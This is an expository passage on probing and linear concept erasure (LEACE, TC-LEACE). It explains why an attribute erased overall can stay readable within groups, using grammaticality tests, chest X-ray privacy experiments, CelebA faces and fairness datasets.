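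The usual score in these tests is the language model's probability for the sentence. Li and Kim compared it with a linear probe in their 25 models. For this experiment, they trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on BLiMP's 67 datasets. The probe generally did worse, but it had to classify each sentence by itself with a fixed threshold, while the probability only had to be higher for the grammatical sentence in each pair.

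That comparison changes both the score and the way of counting, so Li and Kim also scored the probe within pairs. Depending on the model, its accuracy then ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of probability to 6.89 points above it. Probability tended to do better in the smallest models, but the probe's relative performance improved with model size (correlation 0.79), and the probe was more accurate in some of the larger models. The result also depended on the type of grammatical error. The probe was better on some datasets in nearly all models, and probability was better on others. So the probe's poor result with a fixed threshold doesn't show that the representation contains less information about grammar than the probability does. The threshold came from a different collection of sentences, and a general shift in scores between the two collections would cause errors without changing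 the order within any pair.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, provide a cleaner comparison because they evaluated the same scores both ways. They trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They adjusted the probabilities for sentence length. These are some of their results:

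| Test and model | Score | Within pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of words like "themselves", OLMo-2-7B | Probability | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| | Probe | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Agreement of determiner and noun, Gemma-2-2B | Probability | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| | Probe | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Dutch sentences, Llama-3.1-8B | Probability | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| | Probe | 0.77 | 0.65 |

In the first and third tests, probability scores higher within pairs and the probe scores higher on the pooled sentences. Someone who used only one measure would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. For both methods, the pooled score was lower than the within-pair score in all twelve categories of English grammar and all six models. We would expect this from level shifts alone, because each pair contains one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, so knowing which pair a sentence belongs to doesn't help predict whether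 it is grammatical.

Probability shifts between groups because it depends on how common a sentence's words are and how plausible its meaning is, as well as on its grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, but it may well be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something unusual. Within a minimal pair, these influences mostly cancel out. The probe was trained on sentences about many subjects, so a direction that varied strongly with the subject would have caused training errors. Training a model to predict text does not penalize its probabilities for varying with the subject.

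Comparing the members of a pair is a sensitive test of whether a model distinguishes "themselves" from "itself" in a given context. But a tool that judges a single sentence has no second sentence to compare it with, so the pooled score is the relevant one. For such a tool, a within-pair score of 0.99 greatly overstates how useful the probability would be.

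## Why can a property vanish overall and survive within groups?

Researchers sometimes deliberately remove a property from a representation, which is called concept erasure. They might remove gender from the representations of people's biographies before training a classifier to predict professions, or remove grammatical role from a language model's activations to see whether its predictions get worse. They usually check the removal by training a probe for the property on all the examples. Even if this probe does no better than guessing, the property may still be perfectly readable within every group, and standard erasure methods can produce this result.

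### What linear erasure guarantees

Many erasure methods only try to defeat linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines their goal, linear guardedness, in terms of a probe's loss, the penalty for its errors. R linearly guards Y if no linear probe predicts Y with a lower average loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the separate predictions. Squared error and the logarithmic loss that logistic regression minimises are both convex, but the number of wrong answers is not.

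Belrose and colleagues prove that R linearly guards Y exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of Y. If Y is grammatical role, the condition is that subjects and objects have the same average representation.

If subjects and objects have the same average representation, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Replacing each subject's score with the average score for subjects, and each object's score with the average for objects, can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. A linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation, so the two average scores are equal and every noun now has the same score. The result is a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the original probe's. If the average representations differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower logarithmic loss than any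 constant guess.

We can also express the condition as a covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. If Y is 0 or 1 and p is the share of examples with Y = 1, then

Cov(R,Y) = p(1 − p) · (E[R|Y=1] − E[R|Y=0]).

The covariance is a vector that points from one class average to the other, and it is zero exactly when they coincide.

### The smallest change that works

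A simple way to make the averages equal is to delete the direction that runs from one to the other. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves the same guarantee with a smaller change to the representation, in three steps:

1. Whiten the data. Subtract the mean, then stretch and squeeze the space until the representations vary equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the direction along which the whitened data covary with Y, and set every representation's component in that direction to zero. If Y has two values, there is only one such direction.
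3. Undo the whitening, so that what remains returns to its original scale and position.

As a formula,

R′ = R − W⁺PW(R − E[R]),

where W whitens, P keeps only the component along the whitened covariance with Y, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Fitting W and P requires examples labelled with Y, but applying the formula to new examples doesn't.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit of whitening with a representation of two numbers. Let A and Y be independent coin tosses, written as −1 or 1, and let R = (A, A + Y). Only the second number covaries with Y, so the simple method sets it to zero and leaves (A, 0), which is a mean squared distance of 2 from R. LEACE leaves (A, A), which is a mean squared distance of 1 from R. It uses the correlation between the two numbers to recover A, the part of the second number that is independent of Y.

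The LEACE paper proves that no linear map with a constant shift achieves guardedness with a smaller mean squared change than LEACE. In one experiment, LEACE removed 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT by deleting 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, deleted 360 dimensions.

### Two covariances that cancel

LEACE makes the overall covariance zero, but it doesn't use the group label. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into a part within groups and a part between them:

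Cov(R,Y) = E[Cov(R,Y|G)] + Cov(E[R|G], E[Y|G]).

The first term is the average covariance inside the groups. The second is positive if groups with a higher average R also tend to have a higher average Y, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Linear guardedness only requires the sum to be zero, so a positive first term can cancel a negative second term.

For example, take two equally large groups in which Y = 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and let R = Y − (5/3)G:

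| Group | Y | Share of all examples | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | −5/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | −2/3 |

Within each group, R is higher by 1 when Y = 1. But most examples with Y = 1 are in group 1, where R is lower by 5/3. The average of R is therefore the same for both values of Y:

- for Y = 1, 0.8 × (−2/3) + 0.2 × 1 = −1/3
- for Y = 0, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5/3) = −1/3

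The covariance of R and Y is 0.16 inside each group, because they rise together there. The covariance between the groups is −0.16, so the total is zero.

A fully fitted logistic probe therefore gives R a weight of zero. It assigns every example a 50% probability of Y = 1 and is right half the time. But we can classify every example correctly from R if we use a separate threshold for each group, answering 1 when R is above 1/2 in group 0 and above −7/6 in group 1.

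LEACE produces this representation even when the original is just the pair of labels (Y, G). To erase Y, LEACE replaces the first number with the constant 0.5 and the second with G − 0.6Y + 0.3, which is −0.6 times our R, plus a constant. Because G covaries with Y, LEACE subtracts just enough of Y from G to remove the covariance. This subtraction makes Y readable within each group.

The same construction works for any imperfect association between two labels. As before, b is the share of positives that are in group 1 minus the share of negatives that are in group 1 (here 0.6). Whenever b isn't zero, Y − G/b has the same average for both values of Y.

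### A threshold that reads the group

A linear rule can still beat chance under linear guardedness. In our example, we could choose a threshold by hand and predict Y = 1 whenever R is below −1/3. This rule is right 80% of the time.

The rule works only by telling the groups apart. Every example in group 1 has R below −1/3, and every example in group 0 has R above it, so the rule outputs 1 for all of group 1 and 0 for all of group 0. The group label alone would predict Y equally well. The rule also uses R in the wrong direction, since it outputs 1 when R is low, but a lower R means Y = 0 within each group.

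Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because its loss depends on distance as well as on the number of errors. The 80% of examples that the rule classifies correctly lie 1/3 from the average of R, while the 20% it gets wrong lie 4/3 away. Since 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.2 × 4/3, a small weight on R lowers the loss on the near examples by about as much as it raises it on the far ones, to a first approximation. The curvature of the loss then makes the total increase.

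Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give a more general reason to separate loss from accuracy. On balanced data, a probe that always gives the correct answer a probability just above 50% has perfect accuracy, but its logarithmic loss is almost as high as that of a constant guess. They therefore define a separate, accuracy-based form of guardedness.

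The same caution applies to AUROC. Ranking our examples by R itself gives a pooled AUROC of 0.36, or 0.64 with the order reversed. Equal averages don't imply equal rankings. Only the fully fitted probe, whose scores are all tied, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

R still contains all the information about Y and G because it takes a different value for each combination of them. A nonlinear probe could therefore recover both labels without the group label as an input. Two linear classifiers in sequence could do the same. The first would assign one of four classes, one for each value of R, and the second would map that class to Y. Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar construction, with clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane, to show that a representation guarded against one linear classifier may not be guarded against a chain of them.

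### Why one eraser can't do both

He and colleagues show that this leftover signal is unavoidable under fairly ordinary conditions. They consider a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can train a model to detect a collapsed lung. The hospital doesn't want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, because that would disclose how they were treated. In our notation, G is the diagnosis and Y is the chest tube. The two are associated because chest tubes treat collapsed lungs.

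The hospital might want three things:

- Overall, patients with and without a tube have the same average representation.
- Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with and without a tube have the same average representation.
- Patients with and without a collapsed lung have different average representations, so that a linear model can learn the diagnosis.

With two associated labels, the hospital can't have all three. The proof follows directly from the law of total covariance. For two groups, the covariance between them is

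P(G=0) · P(G=1) · (E[R|G=1] − E[R|G=0]) · (P(Y=1|G=1) − P(Y=1|G=0)).

If the averages match within each diagnosis, the within-group covariance is zero and only this product is left. The product can't be zero, because both the average representation and the proportion of patients with a tube differ between the diagnoses. The overall covariance is therefore nonzero, so the averages can't match overall.

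An eraser that makes the overall averages equal and keeps a linear signal for the diagnosis must therefore leave a linear signal for the tube among patients with at least one of the diagnoses. A better algorithm with the same goal can't avoid this. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) modifies LEACE so that it leaves the covariance between R and a second label unchanged. If that label is G, the method preserves the signal for G, which forces a signal for Y to remain within groups. Applied to the pair (Y, G), it keeps the same combination as LEACE, G − 0.6Y, and differs only in where it places that combination.

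The result depends on G having only two values. With more groups, a representation could keep a distinction between them that is unrelated to Y. For example, if the groups were combinations of diagnosis and day of the week, the hospital could keep the day and erase the rest, and the averages could match both overall and within groups. This would not help a hospital that wants to share the diagnosis.

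Overall erasure also makes the group itself harder to read, because the score G − 0.6Y is 0.6 lower when Y = 1. The most common comparison is between a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube and a patient with neither. G alone would separate them by 1, but G − 0.6Y separates them by only 0.4. The gap is wider in a less common comparison, where a patient with a collapsed lung but no tube scores 1.6 higher than one with a tube but no collapsed lung.

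Real scores also contain noise. He and colleagues work out the effect on AUROC for normally distributed scores with the same variance in all four combinations of labels. Suppose the diagnosis has an AUROC of 0.90 among patients with the same tube status. With our rates of 80% and 20%, the common kind of mixed comparison makes up 64% of all pairs, and its AUROC falls to about 0.70. The rare kind makes up 4%, and its AUROC rises to 0.98. The pooled AUROC for the diagnosis drops from 0.90 to about 0.77. The eraser therefore makes the diagnosis less readable, and the inference about tubes that it prevents is one that anyone who knows the diagnosis can still make.

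### Complete independence has the same problem

The linear guarantee makes only the averages equal, so the rest of the two distributions can still differ. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead trains a projection to make the whole distribution of representations the same for each value of Y. If the training succeeds completely, R is independent of Y, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict Y from R alone.

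He and colleagues prove that if Y and G are associated, and R is independent of Y but still contains information about G, then someone who knows G can learn something about Y from R.

Suppose, for contradiction, that R gives no further information about Y once we know the group. Since R contains information about G, some feature of R must be more common in one group than in the other. For example, suppose 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 have the feature, whatever the value of Y. Among examples with Y = 1, 80% are in group 1, so the feature occurs in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of cases. Among examples with Y = 0, 20% are in group 1, so it occurs in 26%. The feature therefore predicts Y overall, which contradicts the assumption that R is independent of Y.

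The only way to make the two rates equal, while keeping the feature informative about the group, is to let it depend on Y inside the groups. These rates would work:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | All examples in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 has the feature | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Group 1 has the feature | 100% | 50% | 60% |

Overall, the feature now occurs in 40% of examples for each value of Y. But in group 0 every example with the feature has Y = 0, and in group 1 every example without it has Y = 1. Researchers on fairness in machine learning call this conflict the incompatibility of independence and separation. A classifier's answers can't be independent of a protected attribute both overall and among people with the same true outcome, unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute or the answers are unrelated to the outcome.

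### Unrelated labels don't make the check safe

If Y and G are unrelated, the covariance between the groups is zero and the conflict disappears. A researcher could arrange this by balancing the dataset so that Y is equally common in every group. Even then, Y may be readable within the groups when an overall probe is at chance, as in the exclusive-or example.

Erasure can even create an exclusive-or. Let Y and G again be independent coin tosses, with Y written as −1 or 1, and let R be a pair of numbers, (Y, 0) in group 0 and (0, Y) in group 1. The two numbers always sum to Y, so before erasure a single linear probe is right every time in both groups.

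The overall covariance with Y points in the direction in which both numbers increase together. LEACE deletes that direction and keeps the difference, the first number minus the second. This difference is Y in group 0 and −Y in group 1, which makes it an exclusive-or of Y and group, so a probe can read Y from it perfectly within each group but not at all overall.

A property can survive within groups because LEACE removes only one direction when Y has two values, while each group can have its own direction. He and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' covariances with Y point along different lines, LEACE leaves a linear signal in at least one group. This condition does not involve the association between Y and G.

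### Erasing within groups instead

He et al. conclude that the hospital should instead aim to remove only the information about chest tubes that the X-ray representations add to the diagnosis. Recipients of the representations are allowed to learn the diagnosis, which already provides some information about chest tubes. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), makes the average representation the same for both values of Y within each group but lets the overall averages differ.

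TC-LEACE calculates the covariance between R and Y separately in each group. It whitens the data as LEACE does, using all examples together, then deletes both groups' directions and undoes the whitening. If the two directions coincide, it deletes only one.

TC-LEACE is the same as running ordinary LEACE on two new targets, one for each group. Each group's target is Y minus the group's average Y for examples in that group, and 0 for all other examples. TC-LEACE therefore makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that meets the within-group condition.

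Applied to the pair (Y, G), with our 80% and 20%, TC-LEACE leaves G unchanged and replaces Y by 0.2 + 0.6G. Each example's own value of Y becomes the average for its group, 0.2 or 0.8. The result can be compared with LEACE and with deleting everything:

| Eraser | What is left of (Y, G) | Same averages overall | Same averages within groups | Linear signal for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.5 and G − 0.6Y + 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
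| TC-LEACE | 0.2 + 0.6G and G | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete everything | Two constants | Yes | Yes | No |

A linear probe for Y scores 80% overall after TC-LEACE and 50% after LEACE, so TC-LEACE looks like the worse eraser by overall accuracy. But someone who already knows the group label can determine Y exactly from LEACE's output, while TC-LEACE's output gives them no further information about Y.

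In general, TC-LEACE leaves an overall covariance with Y equal to

(P(Y=1|G=1) − P(Y=1|G=0)) · Cov(R′,G).

This is precisely the covariance that R′ would have if it carried information about Y only through the group.

Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled with both Y and G. Once it is fitted, the hospital can apply the same map to every image without either label. Fitting a separate eraser for each group would also work within groups, but the hospital would have to know or predict each patient's diagnosis to choose which eraser to apply.

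Deleting a second direction can remove useful information. In the example with two numbers, TC-LEACE deletes both. This removes information about Y from both groups, but it also removes information about group membership, which a nonlinear probe could previously have identified by checking which number was zero.

Like LEACE, TC-LEACE only equalises averages, so a nonlinear probe may still read Y within a group. The averages are also exactly equal only in the data used for fitting, because the deleted direction is an estimate. For LEACE, He and colleagues give a rough formula for the squared distance between the two averages that remains in new data, measured in whitened coordinates:

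(d − 1) / (n · p(1 − p)).

Here d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, half with Y = 1, the formula gives about 0.31. That would allow a linear AUROC of up to about 0.65 on new examples, although a real probe would do worse because it would have to find the remaining direction. For TC-LEACE, n and p refer to a single group, so the hardest groups to protect are small ones and those in which Y is nearly always the same.

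Removing differences within groups can also make a probe more specific to its target. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, where most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women. Before training some of the probes, Klein deleted the directions along which the average representation differed by gender within each occupation. Changing only the gender in a biography still affected these probes' outputs, but less than it affected the other probes' outputs.

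## How much survives removal in measured cases?

The hospital that wants to share X-rays without revealing chest tubes comes from an experiment on real images. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. As before, the group label is the diagnosis, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the target is the tube:

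| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No collapsed lung | 15,871 | 170 |
| Collapsed lung | 1,943 | 1,253 |

A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and in 11% of those without one, so b is about 0.77. Predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.886, the imputation ceiling.

The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays without labels, which turns each image into 768 numbers. He and colleagues split the patients into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They assigned 80% of the remaining patients to the hospital, which used their images to fit the eraser, and 20% to an attacker. The attacker could be a clinic that knows from its own records which of its patients had tubes. It trains on those patients' erased representations, then tries to identify tubes in the test patients, whom neither side has seen.

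One kind of attacker receives only the erased representation, and the other also receives the diagnosis. Each trains a logistic regression and a small neural network and uses whichever does better on validation data. He and colleagues scored the first attacker on all pairs of images and the second only on pairs with the same diagnosis.

### Two checks that miss the tube

The table gives the AUROC before erasure, after LEACE, which equalises the average representation overall, and after TC-LEACE, which equalises it within each diagnosis:

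| Prediction | Before | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without the diagnosis, all pairs | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, with the diagnosis, same-diagnosis pairs | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A hospital that used LEACE might check the result by training a linear probe for the tube on the same data it used to fit the eraser. This probe scored exactly 0.5 every time, but LEACE guarantees that score on that data, so the check would have passed whatever the representation revealed about new patients.

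Among new patients with the same diagnosis, the attack still had an AUROC of 0.771. Its advantage over chance had fallen from 0.370 to 0.271, so about 73% of it remained. If the hospital compared only the attack's overall AUROC of 0.804 with the ceiling of 0.886 for a guess based on the diagnosis, it might wrongly conclude that the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis.

The overall attack also fell so far below the ceiling partly because it made poor use of the association between tubes and collapsed lungs. Through that association, a neural network trained only to detect collapsed lungs in the LEACE-erased images distinguished images with tubes from those without, with an AUROC of 0.880. It had about four times as much training data as the attacker.

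The 95% interval for the within-diagnosis AUROC runs from 0.744 to 0.797, so chance in the test set is unlikely to explain the score. He and colleagues had also trained attackers on shuffled labels to see how high the score could get by chance, and set a threshold of 0.578.

But much of this result depends on very few images. Each test part contains only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. Each of these forms a pair with each of the 3,174 images that show neither, and these pairs make up just over half of all same-diagnosis pairs. The attacker's validation data contained between one and nine such images, too few to choose between the two models by their within-diagnosis score, so He and colleagues had to use the overall score.

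That rule sometimes chose the weaker model for two other networks, BiomedCLIP and DINOv2. Their within-diagnosis scores after LEACE were 0.648 and 0.671, but the neural-network attacker alone reached 0.731 and 0.723. The leak therefore appears in both networks as well as RAD-DINO, though all three results concern the same hospital and pair of labels.

### The cost to the diagnosis

TC-LEACE and LEACE leak almost equally within diagnoses (0.767 and 0.771), and the interval for the difference includes zero. TC-LEACE's overall score is higher (0.857 versus 0.804) because it preserves the link between tubes and collapsed lungs.

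Preserving this link makes the representations much more useful for diagnosis. The AUROC of a linear model for detecting collapsed lungs fell by 0.176 after LEACE but by only 0.042 after TC-LEACE. The neural network lost little in either case, so LEACE had left most of the diagnostic information in place but made it harder for a linear model to use.

About 73% of the linear model's loss after LEACE came from pairs in which one image shows a tube and the other doesn't. The AUROC for distinguishing a collapsed lung with a tube from an image with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For a collapsed lung without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The score G − 0.6Y predicts this pattern.

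TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.808. This suggests that it helps not only because the model can keep using the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

### Forced leakage and estimation error

Because the two kinds of erasure conflict, LEACE must leave some linear signal within at least one diagnosis. This doesn't guarantee that TC-LEACE will do better on new patients, and the linear attacker scored slightly higher after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606).

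The difference came from patients without a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of these patients who had tubes. With so few examples, the rough formula for the remaining distance allows a linear AUROC of up to about 0.98, so the guarantee on the fitting data provides very little assurance for new patients. The actual attacker reached 0.651 in this group.

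To separate this estimation error from the leakage that the theorem forces, He and colleagues fitted the erasers again, this time on the images that the hospital would release. They then repeated the attack within each diagnosis:

| Attacker and patients | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no collapsed lung | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Linear, collapsed lung | 0.530 | 0.483 |
| Neural network, both diagnoses | 0.740 | 0.655 |

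TC-LEACE now reduces the linear attacker to chance, while LEACE leaves a small signal. Much of the earlier 0.606 was therefore estimation error, and the forced linear leak is modest. The larger leak is nonlinear, and neither eraser removes it. He and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing their main results, so it is more exploratory than the rest.

An erasure method can even make a sensitive attribute easier to predict within groups. Weber and colleagues proposed removing such an attribute from chest X-ray representations by subtracting the average difference between patients with and without it. After the subtraction, the neural-network attacker's within-diagnosis AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

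A simple model explains the rise. Suppose a collapsed lung adds a to the representation and a tube adds c. Images with a tube then differ from the others by c + 0.77a on average, because they are also more likely to show a collapsed lung. Subtracting this difference from every image with a tube removes both c and 0.77a. Within each diagnosis, images with a tube now differ from the rest by −0.77a. If the diagnosis has a large enough effect on the representation that 0.77a is larger than c, the tube is easier to detect within each diagnosis after the subtraction than before.

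### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The chest X-rays provide only one strength of association, so He and colleagues also used CelebA to see how the leak varies. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as smiling, black hair and high cheekbones. They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the group and the other as the target. The association |b| ranged from zero to 0.684 and averaged about 0.10. They tested four networks and set aside the photographs of 80% of the people until they had fixed their hypotheses.

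After LEACE, a linear probe again scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The attacks on new people gave these average scores, with the range over the four networks:

| Attacker | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, group unknown, all pairs of images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, group unknown, all pairs of images | 0.863–0.903 |
| Better of the two, group known, same-group pairs | 0.860–0.900 |

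A neural network could predict the target almost as well as before without using the group as an input. The information the linear check missed was therefore mostly nonlinear, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is not entirely a difference between overall and within-group accuracy.

On average, the attacker without the label scored only about 0.003 higher overall than the attacker with the label scored within groups. The difference was 0.008 to 0.010 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs and almost zero for the most weakly associated third. Without one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, the difference still rose with the strength of the association, but roughly half as steeply.

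The linear attackers show a clearer conditional effect. With CLIP, one of the four networks, a logistic regression given the group reached 0.579 within groups after LEACE, and 0.619 in the third of cases with the strongest associations. Some of this effect is estimation error, as with the X-rays, but the law of total covariance predicts its growth with association.

He and colleagues expected TC-LEACE to reduce the loss on the permitted task across all the pairs, counting only comparisons between images that differ in the hidden attribute. The average loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but the hypothesis failed because, after correction for the twelve planned tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the limit of 0.05. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs and made almost no difference in the middle third. In the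 weakest third it made the loss very slightly worse, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one.

The procedure for estimating uncertainty required a minimum number of images for every combination of attributes, and only 356 of the test's 1,000 random resamples met that requirement. The facial attributes also aren't sensitive in themselves, so the experiment is better evidence about erasure methods than about privacy.

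He and colleagues tested only linear erasers, and a nonlinear one can do much better against neural networks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes a test on short biographies. After erasure, three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender, while probes for profession still reached 73% to 75% accuracy. These accuracies are over all the biographies together, so gender could still be readable among people with the same profession.

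### Training for invariance

The clearest cases of a low overall score and a high within-group score come from networks trained to hide a demographic attribute. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes representations trained to predict an outcome, such as whether someone has a high-level occupation, while hiding the person's sex or race. In this case, the outcome is the group label and the demographic attribute is the probe's target.

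The study compared ordinary training with two kinds of invariance. Overall invariance requires the representations of men and women, for example, to have the same distribution. Within-outcome invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome. The main method, fair normalizing flows, estimates the distribution for each demographic group and trains the representation to make these distributions more similar.

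For the main comparison, Parikh and colleagues widened the difference in outcomes artificially. In the Dutch census data, they removed half of the women with high-level occupations, which left 20% of women and 62% of men in such jobs. They made similar changes to the other datasets. Their probes included logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, and the table gives the highest AUROC that any of them reached:

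| Data and hidden attribute | Difference in outcome rates | Ordinary training: overall, within | Overall invariance: overall, within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, sex | 0.42 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.52, 0.79 |
| Adult income, sex | 0.25 | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.85 |
| Communities and Crime, racial composition | 0.54 | 0.79, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.73 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.13 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.69 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.30 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.63 |
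| Chest X-rays, fluid in the lungs, sex | 0.10 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart, sex | 0.08 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.65 |

In the Dutch data, training for overall invariance brought the overall probe almost to chance, but a probe could still predict sex as well as before among people with the same outcome. The artificial change in the data can't fully explain this, because with the natural proportions, the scores after the same training were 0.52 overall and 0.76 within outcomes.

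In the Adult income data, both scores fell, but the overall score fell much further. Before the training, sex was almost perfectly readable within outcomes, possibly because the data include family relationships such as "husband" and "wife". In the communities and crime data, the within-outcome score rose while the overall score fell. These figures are less reliable because the dataset has only 1,994 communities, 400 of them in the test set.

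Each score is the best result from several probes, so all of them may be slightly too high. The within-outcome figure may also describe the more revealing outcome rather than an average of the two. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as 0.52 to 0.79.

### When the training creates the signal

On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also varied the strength of the invariance requirement. As it went from weakest to strongest, the within-outcome score for sex rose from 0.61 to 0.79, so requiring more overall invariance made sex easier to read among people with the same outcome. The step from 0.77 after ordinary training to 0.79 is weaker evidence, because it might only mean that the invariance training failed to remove information that was already readable.

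Applying the requirement only to the model's final score, a single number that estimates how likely someone is to have a high-level occupation, had the same effect. Probes that predicted sex from this number alone fell from 0.70 to 0.54 overall but rose from 0.64 to 0.77 among people with the same outcome.

In these data, an accurate score is higher on average for men because more men have high-level occupations. To give men and women the same distribution of scores, the training has to lower men's scores relative to those of women with the same outcome. A low score among people in high-level occupations is then a sign that the person is a man. The eraser in the G − 0.6Y example did the same thing with the averages.

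Requiring overall invariance also makes the predictions worse. When Parikh and colleagues applied it to the whole representation, the AUROC for occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Within-outcome invariance lowered it only to 0.89, and a probe for sex then scored 0.68 overall and 0.56 within outcomes. Knowing the occupation alone would be enough to produce the overall score, since it is below the imputation ceiling of 0.71.

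The evidence for within-outcome invariance is less secure than the evidence for the harm done by overall invariance, because the main results and the appendix agree only for overall invariance. After training for within-outcome invariance on the Adult data, the within-outcome score is 0.55 in the main results but 0.78 to 0.83 in the separate runs listed in the appendix. The gap is smaller for the Dutch data, with 0.56 in the main results and about 0.61 in the appendix.

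### When both scores fall together

On the chest X-rays, training for overall invariance reduced the scores of both probes for sex from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.65, and the AUROC for each diagnosis fell by only 0.01. The training had not made the representation invariant, because even a score of 0.62 is well above chance and above the ceiling of about 0.55 that the diagnosis alone would allow. The small drop in AUROC therefore doesn't show that overall invariance is harmless here. The theorem about forced leakage also doesn't apply, because the representation still reveals the target overall.

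Other methods removed even less information about sex. Adversarial training, in which the network is trained to prevent a second network from identifying sex, left probe scores of about 0.95 both overall and within diagnoses. Yet it reduced the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions for fluid in the lungs from 0.147 to 0.069. A model's predictions can therefore appear fairer even though a probe can still identify sex almost perfectly from its representation.

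In a smaller exploratory study on the same images, with one training run per setting, the best probe still scored about 0.96 after LEACE, the same as without erasure. Combining LEACE with random nonlinear features brought linear probes close to chance, but nonlinear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91, a gap also seen with the CelebA faces.

### When the outcome rates change

A representation can be invariant in one population and not in another, even if the network stays the same. In the table of feature rates for complete independence, 80% of the examples with Y = 1 and 20% of those with Y = 0 were in group 1, and the feature occurred in 40% of the examples for each value of Y. If half of the examples for each value of Y were in group 1 instead, the same rates within the groups would give 25% for Y = 1 and 62.5% for Y = 0. The feature would then predict Y overall, even though Y and the group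 would be unrelated.

The cancellation behind overall invariance depends on the proportion of examples in each group. Invariance within groups survives a change in these proportions as long as the inputs within each group stay the same.

Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal outcome rates and evaluating their predictions, not probes, on data where the rates differed. Under overall invariance, the gap between demographic groups in the share of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Under within-outcome invariance, it grew from 0.01 to 0.32, as it should when outcomes become more unequal. But the gap in error rates, which is measured among people with the same outcome, stayed small, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

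These changes in outcome rates all came from deleting examples. In practice, a disease that becomes more common in one group may also look different in that group, in which case invariance within outcomes could fail too.

### Large gaps and small ones

The within-outcome score was far above the overall score only when removal worked against every probe used in the overall test. On the Dutch census data, even the best of several probes scored only 0.52 overall, but the within-outcome score was 0.79. Knowing the group added little on the CelebA faces, where a neural network could still predict the target overall after LEACE, or on Parikh and colleagues' chest X-rays, where the best probe could still predict sex.

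He and colleagues' X-rays fall between these cases. The overall test missed the leak because the strong association between diagnosis and tubes had raised the score that the hospital would tolerate. The within-diagnosis score of 0.771 is slightly lower than the overall score of 0.804, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that the overall test had missed nothing. The overall score includes what can be predicted about tubes from the diagnosis, which alone could account for a score as high as 0.886.

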